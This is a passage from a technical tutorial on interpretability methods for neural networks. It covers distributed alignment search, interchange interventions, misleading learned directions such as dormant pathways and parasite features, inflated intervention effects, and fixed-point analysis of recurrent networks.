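Steps 1 and 2 require the researcher to do a lot of searching. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training separately for each value of k and keeping the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns both the directions and how many to use. The researcher still has to search for the site, and each new layer or word needs its own training. *PLOT* (2026) tries to narrow the choice of site by first matching the effects of interventions on the algorithm's variables to those of interventions at many sites.

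### The direction that passes in the XOR network

For the four-unit network, let the hypothesised algorithm compute V = A XOR B and output V. Take the single direction

$$r = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which puts equal weight on h1 and h2 and none on the other units. The state's value along r is √2 when V = 1 and 0 when V = 0. Swapping this value from source to base has the same effect as patching both duplicates, so the output is the source's V, as the algorithm predicts, on all 64 pairs of inputs. IIA is 100%.

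Swapping h1 alone again scores 75%. Swapping along the direction with equal weights on h1, h2 and h4, the incorrect direction that the probe learned when trained only on inputs with B = 0, also scores 75%. DAS would do no better than that probe if it too used only pairs of inputs with B = 0, because this direction passes every test on those inputs.

DAS relies on gradients, so it would need the smooth version of the output. Also, r isn't the only direction that scores 100%. A direction with weights of about 0.68 on each of h1 and h2 and 0.25 on h4 does too, because small errors don't change the output unless they cross the threshold.

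### Testing a stated role

In this framework, Geiger and colleagues treat plain activation patching as a test of a three-variable chain from the input through an intermediate variable to the output. The chain doesn't specify what the intermediate variable represents, so almost any effect of patching is enough to pass the test. A fuller algorithm specifies what the part computes, from which inputs, and how later steps use the result, and each of these claims can turn out to be wrong.

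*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds four numbers. One unit holds the sum of the first two and another holds the sum of the last two. On the input 3, 4, 5, 2, both units hold 7 and contribute equally to the answer of 14, so a method that gives each unit one importance score cannot distinguish them. Interchange interventions can, because they replace one unit's value with the value it takes on a different source input. With the source 1, 1, 5, 2, replacing the first unit's value changes the answer to 9, while replacing the second's leaves it at 14.

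The same paper compared the method with probing on a BERT model trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences that both contain words such as "every" and "no". Probes could decode the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location examined, and subtracting accuracy on a control task made no real difference to this result. Interchange interventions that should have changed the model's answer succeeded at only a few locations.

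The contrast is starker in the XOR network, where a linear probe reads A from the hidden layer perfectly but DAS fails. Suppose the hypothesis is that the layer holds A as a variable, which the network later combines with B. Take A = B = 0 as the base and A = B = 1 as the source, with the same C. Swapping in A from the source should change the output from 0 to 1, and so should the same swap with base and source exchanged. But the two hidden states differ only in h4, and the difference changes sign when they are exchanged, so any fixed set of directions that raises h1 + h2 in one case lowers it by the same amount in the other. No choice of directions can pass both tests, because the network has already combined A with B.

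A hypothesised variable can score perfectly and still describe a subspace's contents too coarsely. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* applied DAS to a BERT model that judges sentence pairs differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The hypothesised variable was whether one word entails the other, and it reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9. The paper then tested whether part of that subspace acted as the identity of a single word, by learning a second rotation inside it, and found a part that did, with an IIA of up to 0.98. At that layer the model apparently stored the identities of both words, from which later layers could compute the entailment relation. The same check on the object-matching network scored about 0.51, so there the subspace did seem to hold the relation itself. Checking for finer variables inside a successful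 one takes little extra work and seems worth doing routinely.

A learned direction can also succeed by a spurious route, the subject of *Parasite Features* (2026).

### Hypotheses that hold for some inputs

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm on every pair of inputs. An IIA of 70% is hard to interpret because the algorithm might be right for most inputs or slightly wrong for all of them. Geiger and colleagues used 1,000 inputs, which gave a million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of inputs within which every swap succeeded in both directions. This criterion is strict because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same set. They also required at least one swap in the set to change the answer.

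In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then tested which variables each layer held by copying activations from one sum into the run on another. For example, they could copy the activations for a hypothesised variable from 4 + 5 + 6 into the run on 1 + 2 + 3. If those activations hold the first number, the model should output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they hold the sum of the first two, it should output 9 + 3 = 12. The three numbers were separate up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. In the layers between, each hypothesis that the model had added two of the numbers was partly right, and the sum of the first two fitted better than the other two partial sums.

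The hypothesis "this layer holds the total" scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. The swap carries over the whole answer, as copying all four hidden units of the XOR network did, so it does not test the steps in between. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model.

The method assigns each input to a hypothesis that fits it, or to the trivial model if none does. The researcher sets a minimum interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and a greedy search then looks for the assignment that explains the most inputs. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, single hypotheses at layer 10 covered at most half of the 64 inputs at an IIA of 100%. One pair of hypotheses covered 75%, and the best pair covered 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, alone or combined.

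Some of this gain is automatic. The search starts with the single hypothesis that covers the most inputs and can only add to it, and it scores swaps only between inputs assigned to the same hypothesis. It also sorts the inputs using the same results it reports. A rule that predicted the right hypothesis for new inputs would be stronger evidence that the network switches between methods.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) group inputs whose swaps succeed with each other, then train a classifier to predict the group of an unseen input. Their clearest case is a GPT-2 model trained to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3. They began with only the final answer as a variable, and distributed alignment search (DAS) found a site before the last position with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.78. Most of the inputs that worked at this site had o1 AND o2 false, which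 makes the answer equal to o3.

This helps explain the 0.78. If each of the three conditions is true half the time, a site holding only o3 would score 0.81 when tested for the final answer. Li and colleagues then added o1 AND o2 as a variable, repeated the procedure on it, and recovered the whole formula in two rounds.

Another test gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the sentence's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions, and the successes clustered at the first three positions and the last. A rule based on position selected a group of inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%. A classifier using the model's internal features selected a group with an IIA of 98%, in which 97% of pairs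 passed in both directions. The position hypothesis therefore seems right near the ends of the list and wrong in the middle, a pattern that earlier researchers had found by inspecting each position.

High scores within a group can also mean little. A learned subspace of Llama-3.1-8B for the language spoken in a city scored 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. The 98% is even weaker evidence than this suggests, because swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer as "English", so a swap with no effect would pass. This test also needs the rule that at least some swaps must change the answer.

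### What the researcher has to supply

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first specifies an algorithm and then searches for where it sits in the network. The researcher supplies the algorithm, including its variables and rules, as well as the pairs of inputs, the sites to try and usually the number of directions. The researcher also chooses which translations to allow, here rotations, and the conclusion depends on that choice.

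Matching variables to a hypothesised algorithm can take many attempts, even on a toy problem. For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues trained 216 alignments, covering six hypotheses, 12 layers and three subspace sizes, and then 96 more with smaller subspaces.

These methods can only test for variables that someone has proposed. If someone tested the XOR network's hidden layer only for A and for B, both tests would fail, and the scores would not point to A XOR B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama handles cyclic concepts with base-10 addition, but somebody had to think of base-10 addition before using DAS to look for it. Sorting the failures can suggest a missing variable, as it did for the logic formula. However, Li and colleagues note that their method still starts from a given task and a candidate hypothesis, and that they tried it mostly on hypotheses with a single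 variable. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing causal discovery algorithm can recover an abstraction without a proposed one, assuming, among other things, that many low-level variables do similar jobs.

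## When a successful learned intervention has not found the variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS) returns a direction d along which swapping values between runs produces the output that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. The natural conclusion is that the network keeps the variable along d and computes its answer from it. To see what this conclusion assumes, take the DAS swap for a single direction, with base state h_b and source state h_s:

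$$h' = h_b + \big(d \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,d.$$

The bracket computes a single number from the two states, and d converts that number into a change to the base state. The swap succeeds if the number depends on the variable and the change moves the output in the right direction.

Concluding that the intervention found the variable also requires that, in ordinary runs, later layers get the variable from the same part of the state that supplied the copied number. An intervention can succeed without this if its direction mixes two unrelated directions, because one can supply the number while the other changes the output. In the four-unit XOR network, the direction r, which weights h1 and h2 equally, meets this requirement because the sum h1 + h2 carries A XOR B and the output depends on that same sum.

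### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network takes a number x and computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The number reaches the output through h3. Unit h1 also holds x, but it is causally disconnected because the output does not depend on it. Unit h2 is dormant, which means that it is 0 on every input but would change the output if set to another value.

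A swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves h3 unchanged, because v has no weight on it. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap adds 2 to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's answer. The swap produces the source's answer for every pair of inputs, because the difference between the inputs in the disconnected unit, h1, determines how much the swap changes the dormant unit, h2, which does affect the output.

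The same mechanism appeared in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary name task. Some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this signal to choose a name. The MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, lies between these two groups of heads. It computes 3,072 activations, and a weight matrix W turns these into 768 numbers to add to the hidden state. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect, because W sends them to zero. Earlier work found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

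DAS nevertheless found a direction in the MLP that seemed to hold the name's position. Makelov and colleagues compared it with a direction that DAS found in the hidden state after the same layer. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by logit difference, where 100% means the preference is gone. The share of answers that flipped is in brackets.

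| What they swapped | In the MLP | In the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only its part that later weights read | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only its part that later weights ignore | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but swapping only one direction in it removed almost half of the model's original preference. Most of that effect depended on the part of the direction that W sends to zero. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect without the corresponding part. This comparison is less exact because every direction in the hidden state is read by at least one later head, so Makelov and colleagues counted only what the three name movers read.

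The directions were tested on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so the MLP result doesn't come from memorising training pairs. Searching for 100 directions instead of one slightly strengthened the effect.

We should expect such directions in many layers. Suppose one part of a network sends a signal to a later part through the hidden state, and an MLP between them plays no role. Some direction in the MLP's activations will still write into the signal's direction, because W can produce any output. The MLP also receives the hidden state as input, so its activations will usually vary with the signal, including in the dimensions that W ignores. DAS can combine a direction that writes into the signal's direction with one that varies with the signal. This can happen even if the MLP has learned nothing. When Makelov and colleagues replaced an MLP's weights with random ones,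 they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

They repeated the experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL. Intervening on learned directions in the MLPs could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but the change disappeared when they dropped the ignored part or swapped the whole MLP activation. They also showed that a popular fact-editing method, which makes a small change to W, is nearly equivalent to a one-direction intervention in layers 20 to 35. This would explain an earlier finding that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

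### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". The directions along which a network's states vary across inputs need not match the directions that later weights respond to. A direction that describes the computation correctly may therefore include a component that has no effect on the output of those weights.

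They use the three-unit network as an example. The correct direction there is h3, or (0, 0, 1), and its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only that part moves the output from 1 to 1.8, while the full swap moves it to 5, so the correct direction would count as an illusion under this test.

The calculation leaves the readable part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' test scales it back to length 1 and swaps along that direction. With the scaling, the output reaches 5 and h3 passes, but the spurious direction v passes too because its readable part points the same way. Without the scaling, v keeps 40% of its effect and h3 keeps only 20%, so the spurious direction looks better than the correct one. Either way, the test can't separate them in this network, where the output reads only one direction. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where W reads 768 directions.

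Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right. They would read this as a failure to find anything. Logit difference can make a trivial change look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its advantage in logits halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often share a signal, so three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer.

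The factual experiment has a different weakness. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it only had to produce one answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

Their own run on the name task agrees with the original. DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% in the hidden state and 4% in the MLP. Someone who looked only at IIA would not have placed the variable in the MLP, so this is a poor example of a researcher being misled. High IIA can still mislead, though, because the direction v in the three-unit network scores 100%.

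Researchers still disagree about how to describe an unused route that an intervention can open. Wu and colleagues would call a well-supported case latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real position signals that cancel out, since the sum and difference of a disconnected direction and a dormant direction form such a pair. They think this is unlikely because the same cancellation would have to occur in almost every MLP between two communicating parts. The random-weight result supports their view, because if the route exists regardless of what the MLP has learned, finding it is little evidence of what training put there.

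### Parasite features

A direction can mislead even if neither of its components is dormant or disconnected. *Parasite Features* describes directions that combine two things a network represents but never connects.

Someone could take a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects and add a unit that outputs −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The unit has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. They could then choose the direction halfway between this unit and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the value along this direction from a sentence about a woman into "The man next to the counter" can change the next word from "is" to "are". A researcher might conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

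The XOR network already has such a unit, h3, which holds the irrelevant bit C. The direction halfway between h3 and r is

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\ 0\right).$$

Suppose the base has A = B = C = 0 and the source differs only in that C = 1. The two states differ only in h3, by 1, so the swap adds 0.71 times d to the base state. This raises h1 + h2 from 0 to 0.71, which is above the threshold of 0.5, and the output flips to 1. The output changes even though the network never uses C, because the swap changes h1 + h2, which the network uses for A XOR B.

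In *Parasite Features*, a discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from those that don't, with a gap between the two groups. A steering direction controls an output, with states far enough along it one way producing one behaviour and states far enough the other way producing the opposite. A parasite feature uses a discriminative direction to push states along a steering direction that is causally independent of it in the network. The paper leaves "causally independent" partly informal, but suggests two signs of it. The properties may be unrelated in the training data, like gender and verb number, or moving along the discriminative direction may not change where along the steering direction the output switches.

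How easily a search finds such a link depends on the maps it allows. Standard DAS uses rotations, so it must take the number and make the push along the same direction. A general invertible linear map can use two different directions, a and b:

$$h' = h_b + \big(a \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,b, \qquad a \cdot b = 1.$$

Let a be a discriminative direction u and let b = u + λs, where s is a steering direction at right angles to u. The condition a · b = 1 then holds for every λ, so increasing λ can make the push along s arbitrarily strong. The only limit is that inputs within one group must lie close enough together along u, or swaps between them would change the output too. A rotation that mixes u and s equally can't amplify the push. Its push along s includes only half of the difference along u, so the two groups must be far apart along u. *Parasite Features* proves a version of the result for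 each kind of map.

One step in the proofs needs an extra condition. The proofs show that a swap between two inputs of the same group leaves the network's output unchanged. This output matches the hypothesised algorithm's only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer without a swap. It does for addition, but not for gender and verb number. After "The woman next to the counter", the algorithm outputs "are" and the network outputs "is". Comparing their outputs on ordinary sentences would be enough to reject the gender hypothesis.

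The paper's experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, then swapped one of those coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1b, this linked subject gender to verb number much more effectively than rotation alone, but in GPT-2 medium the two methods worked about equally well. At GPT-2 medium's best layer, each raised the odds of the target verb form over the other form by a factor of about 12. Restricting the search to rotations therefore doesn't reliably prevent an intervention from succeeding without finding the variable.

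The addition experiment is more worrying because researchers do expect to find a carry variable. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations had failed to locate a carry in it. With the slightly more flexible map, swaps at layer 20 changed the tens digit as predicted. Three further tests suggest that the map did this by linking unrelated directions.

The first test moved sums to points all over the two-coordinate plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry and sums without one formed separate clusters, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The answer changed by +10 or −10 only along the other diagonal. In the same test on whether the subject was singular or plural, which does control the verb, each cluster lay in the region that produced its own verb form.

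In the second test, the map learned to change the answer by an amount other than 10 whenever the carry changed. It reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible addition algorithm adds 3 because of a carry, so the map's success at changing the answer by 10 is weak evidence that the model adds using a carry.

Finally, ablating the two coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. Self-repair may have hidden some of the damage. These tests don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, because the model could represent it nonlinearly or somewhere else.

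These links can generalise. For a sentiment task, the paper trained a map to make Llama judge a review's sentiment by whether the review concerned entertainment or food. On nouns and adjectives absent from the training data, swapping the topic still made the target sentiment 37 times more probable relative to the other.

### Effects larger than the network's own

On the benchmark CausalGym, copying only the direction learned by DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the entire hidden state, even though the entire state includes that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains how copying one direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole state.

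Let z be the logit difference between the source's answer and the base's. Write Δ = h_s − h_b for the difference between the states, and w for the gradient of z with respect to the state. Treating z as linear between the two states, as attribution patching does, gives w · Δ as the effect of copying the whole state. A swap along a direction d of length 1 adds (d · Δ)d to the state, so it changes z by (w · d)(d · Δ). Now take a full set of directions d₁, …, d_D at right angles to each other. Since Δ is the sum of its parts along them,

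$$w \cdot \Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{D} (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta).$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the effects of the other parts add up to a negative number.

The parasitic direction in the XOR network illustrates this exactly, because h1 + h2 is a linear function of the state. Swapping C along d raises h1 + h2 by 0.71, and swapping it along (1/2, 1/2, −1/√2, 0) lowers it by 0.71. The two remaining directions have no effect on it, so the changes cancel when the whole state is copied, which changes C but leaves h1 + h2 at 0.

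The excess can occur without an irrelevant variable. Suppose the input moves the state by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, as does a swap along Δ. A swap along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21. It moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, which the input doesn't change. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but a swap along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the dormant-pathway case.

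DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions with large effects. When all pairs share the same gradient direction, at an angle θ to the average change in the state, the largest possible effect of one direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole. Just before the output, the median angle on tasks with two possible answers was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

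*Whose Effect Is It?* measured how much the effect of a DAS intervention exceeds the correct total effect, T, on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. T is known exactly at the last hidden state before the output, because copying the whole state from another input has the same effect as switching to that input. The DAS effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T.

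Changing only the objective removed most of the excess. With the same models, tasks and initial directions, a loss that penalised the squared distance from T produced effects whose median distance from T was 3.0%. This is strong evidence that the objective causes the excess.

The pattern continued deeper inside six of the smaller models, where DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Training DAS to match T didn't solve the problem there, because a single place usually passes on only part of the total effect. Training it to match the effect of copying the whole state at the same place did solve it. But the size of the effect is then set by training, so it can't be used to judge whether the direction is the right one.

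Much of the excess came from changes in attention. A learned swap can make later heads attend to a position they would otherwise give little attention to. Holding attention at its values from the base run removed 58% of the excess, while whole-state copying kept 90% of its effect under the same constraint.

The reference could be too low if copying the whole state also copies something that works against the variable. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, the source often has a different noun as well as a different number. In the paper's rebuilt pairs, where only the number changed, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task.

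The paper recommends reporting, beside every learned effect, the effect of copying the whole state at the same place in the network. The researcher copies that state both alone and together with one other part of the same layer, and uses whichever result gives the place the larger contribution. If the learned effect is larger than that contribution, the researcher should attribute the difference to training. If copying the whole state has no detectable effect, the learned effect is not evidence that the network uses that place. The researcher should also repeat the swap with attention held fixed. These checks take at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training.

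The table shows the results of this check on the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" in a model with half a billion parameters. Effects are given as multiples of T.

| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
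| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Just before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Going by the learned effects alone, "cherished" at layer 10 seems more important than "sweet" at layer 8. The whole-state effects reverse that order.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state is not enough to tell whether the direction is right. On the name task, the hidden-state direction had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), yet Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation. The spurious direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

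The comparison also requires suitable pairs of inputs. In the earlier addition example, swapping the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should give 32, but copying the whole state should give 77, so copying the whole state can't serve as a reference for the size of the carry's effect. A source such as 10 + 22 would work, because it has no carry and its answer is 32. But that pair can't distinguish the carry from the whole answer, so a researcher needs both kinds of pair.

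### Checks on a learned direction

Each check below is useful against some of these failures and blind to others.

| Check | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new words and sentence templates | A direction fitted to its training pairs | The link from food to sentiment |
| Compare network and algorithm without a swap | A hypothesis that is wrong about ordinary behaviour | The carry link in Llama |
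| Copy the whole state at the same place | An effect that the network doesn't produce there | The three-unit example |
| Drop the part that later weights ignore | An effect that depends on a disconnected part | A link between two directions that later layers both read |
| Train the same kind of map to produce an absurd effect | Treating success as strong evidence when almost any effect is achievable | A spurious link that works only for the predicted effect |
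| Ablate the direction | A direction that the network can do without | The XOR network's parasitic direction |

In the last row, removing the component along d from every hidden state lowers the XOR network's accuracy to 75%. Accuracy falls because d includes some of h1 and h2, so the drop doesn't show that the network uses C.

The first step is still to test the intervention on new examples, which can save the trouble of interpreting a direction that doesn't work. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a Boundless DAS search for the carry in four-digit addition, run on two versions of a model from different stages of its training. The learned regions took up about half of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state, yet they produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% of held-out problems in one version and 12.5% in the other. Performance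 was already poor on the examples used to choose between training runs, so these regions were not evidence of a carry variable.

Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the hidden state rather than inside an MLP. All of a layer's updates to a position pass through that position's hidden state, so a signal there can't bypass the intervention on its way to later layers. This helps with the kind of dormant pathway they found, but it doesn't prevent parasite features or inflated effects, both of which researchers have found in hidden states.

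A stricter check tests whether the components that compute the variable write along the learned direction and whether the components that use the variable read from it. For the name task, Makelov and colleagues confirmed that the heads known to signal the name's position write along the learned hidden-state direction. They then used the name movers' attention scores to calculate the direction those heads are most sensitive to. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. In the XOR network, d fails the same check because C enters the hidden layer only through h3, and the output is computed only from h1 and h2.

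## Variables as states of a dynamical system

A recurrent network is a dynamical system because it applies the same update, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, at every step. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines the state of such a system as the set of variables that, together with the current input, determines what happens next without any further record of the past. The four-unit XOR network has no state in this sense, because nothing carries over from one input to the next.

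A recurrent network can store a variable it needs later only in parts of its hidden state that preserve information. If it has to remember a number for 50 steps, that number must survive 50 applications of F, while most other differences between hidden states may fade within a few steps. A researcher can therefore look for what persists and then work out how inputs change it. This search needs no labels or hypothesised algorithm, but interpreting the persistent quantity requires knowledge of the task.

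### Fixed points and memory times

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) proposed finding such points by optimisation and then examining how the network behaves around them. For a network that updates in discrete steps, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a constant input x. This is usually zero, but if the network works under a steady input, x has to include it.
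2. Run the trained network on its task and pick a few hundred of the hidden states it visits.
3. Starting from each of these states, keep the weights fixed and adjust h to reduce

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2,$$

which is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step.

4. Keep the points where q is zero (fixed points) or very small (slow points).
5. At each of these points, compute the Jacobian J, the table of rates at which each entry of the next state changes with each entry of the current one.

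Running the network until it settles would find only stable fixed points and miss saddles, which attract the state from most directions but repel it along one or a few. Saddles matter because they lie on the boundary between states that end up in different places. Starting the search from states the network visits keeps it close to the network's normal operation, though the optimisation can still end at a state the network never reaches.

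Close to a fixed point, the update is approximately linear. A small deviation δ from the point becomes roughly Jδ after one step. An eigenvector of J is a direction along which the deviation keeps its direction and only changes by a factor, the eigenvalue λ. After k steps the factor is $\lambda^k$, which gives each direction a memory time,

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|,$$

the number of steps in which a deviation shrinks to about 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives about 100 steps and 0.9 gives about 9.5. With an eigenvalue of 1, the deviation never fades. With an eigenvalue above 1 it grows, and τ then measures how quickly. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate.

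At a slow point, the state drifts a little at every step. Sussillo and Barak argue that slow points are still worth studying, because few tasks need infinite memory and a network may learn to keep a value only for as long as its task requires.

### A running total in two units

Consider two units with no bias, no activation function and every weight equal to 0.5:

$$h_{1,t} = h_{2,t} = 0.5\,h_{1,t-1} + 0.5\,h_{2,t-1} + 0.5\,x_t.$$

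Adding the two activations gives the previous sum plus $x_t$, so $h_1 + h_2$ is a running total. If the network starts at (0, 0) and the inputs are 3, −1 and 2, the states are (1.5, 1.5), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the totals are 3, 2 and 4.

Because the update is linear, the Jacobian is the same everywhere:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The recurrent weight matrix has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1). Without input, the state (3, 1) moves to (2, 2) in one step and stays there, so the network keeps the sum of the two activations and discards their difference. Half the squared distance the state moves in one step is $q(h) = (h_1 - h_2)^2/4$, which is zero wherever the activations are equal. These fixed points form a line attractor, a line along which the network can store a continuous quantity. A search for zeros of $q$ would find points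 scattered along this line, which would show that the network stores one number. To learn that the number is a running total, the researcher has to check how inputs move the state along the line.

If the recurrent weights were 0.495, the eigenvalue along (1, 1) would be 0.99. The only fixed point would be (0, 0), and nearby points on the line would be slow points. A total of 4 would decay to about 1.5 after 100 steps.

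In this network the same direction takes in the input and stores the result, but the two can differ. Suppose unit 1 keeps its own value and unit 2 copies unit 1:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The fixed points are again the states with equal activations. A pulse that adds 1 to unit 1 takes the state from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), where it stays. A pulse that adds 1 to unit 2 takes it to (0, 1) and then back to (0, 0). When one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are smaller, a pulse p leaves a lasting change of

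$$(\ell \cdot p)\, r.$$

The right eigenvector r, here (1, 1), satisfies Jr = r and points along the line. The left eigenvector ℓ, here (1, 0), satisfies ℓJ = ℓ, is scaled so that ℓ · r = 1, and determines how much of a pulse the network keeps. Both pulses make the same angle with the line, so we cannot tell from that angle which one the network will remember.

### Memories in trained networks

Sussillo and Barak tried the procedure on networks that they had trained without specifying a mechanism. One network, with 1,000 units, had to store three bits, each set by a pulse of +1 or −1. Searches that started from 600 states the network had visited found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles with one unstable direction. To check whether the network switches memories through a saddle, Sussillo and Barak gradually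 raised the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle, then crossed over to the new memory. Two other fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use, so a fixed point does not necessarily have a role in the task.

A second network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to remember two numbers. It had only two exact fixed points, but the search also found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At each of these, perturbations along two directions lasted a very long time, while those along the rest faded quickly. The network's state drifts along the sheet too slowly to matter much within a trial of about 30 seconds. A search restricted to exact fixed points would have missed this memory.

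They then replaced the network with a patchwork of linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points, always using the system for the nearest point. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store it and move the previous pulse into the slot that held the one before it. The patchwork stored the new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 but moved the previous one with an error of 0.074, about 11 times as large.

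Fixed points can be informative even when the state stays far away from them. A third network produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, depending on a constant input. With that input included, the search found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, and the complex eigenvalues there closely predicted the frequency. This doesn't work for every task, because some networks operate without any fixed points.

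### Counting positive and negative words

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a practical language task, judging whether reviews are positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets. Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and discards, trained on Yelp reviews.

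Without input, this network's state almost stopped changing within a few steps from every starting state tested. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. The curve's main direction matched the weights that turn the final state into an answer. The slowest direction had a memory time of roughly 1,000 words, the next two had about 100, and the others were shorter. Since the average review is about 175 words long, very few directions can carry evidence from the first word to the last.

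To see what the network stores along the curve, Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated the lasting effect of single words,

$$(\ell \cdot J_{\text{in}}\,x)\, r,$$

where x is the word's input vector and $J_{\text{in}}$ is the table of rates at which the next state changes with the input. Words such as "great" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. The network therefore keeps a running score of positive and negative words, much as the two-unit network keeps a running total.

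The Jacobians come from the network's update rule, so unlike a probe's weights, they predict what a small change in the state or the input would do. The evidence is strongest for small changes near the fixed points and weaker for whole reviews.

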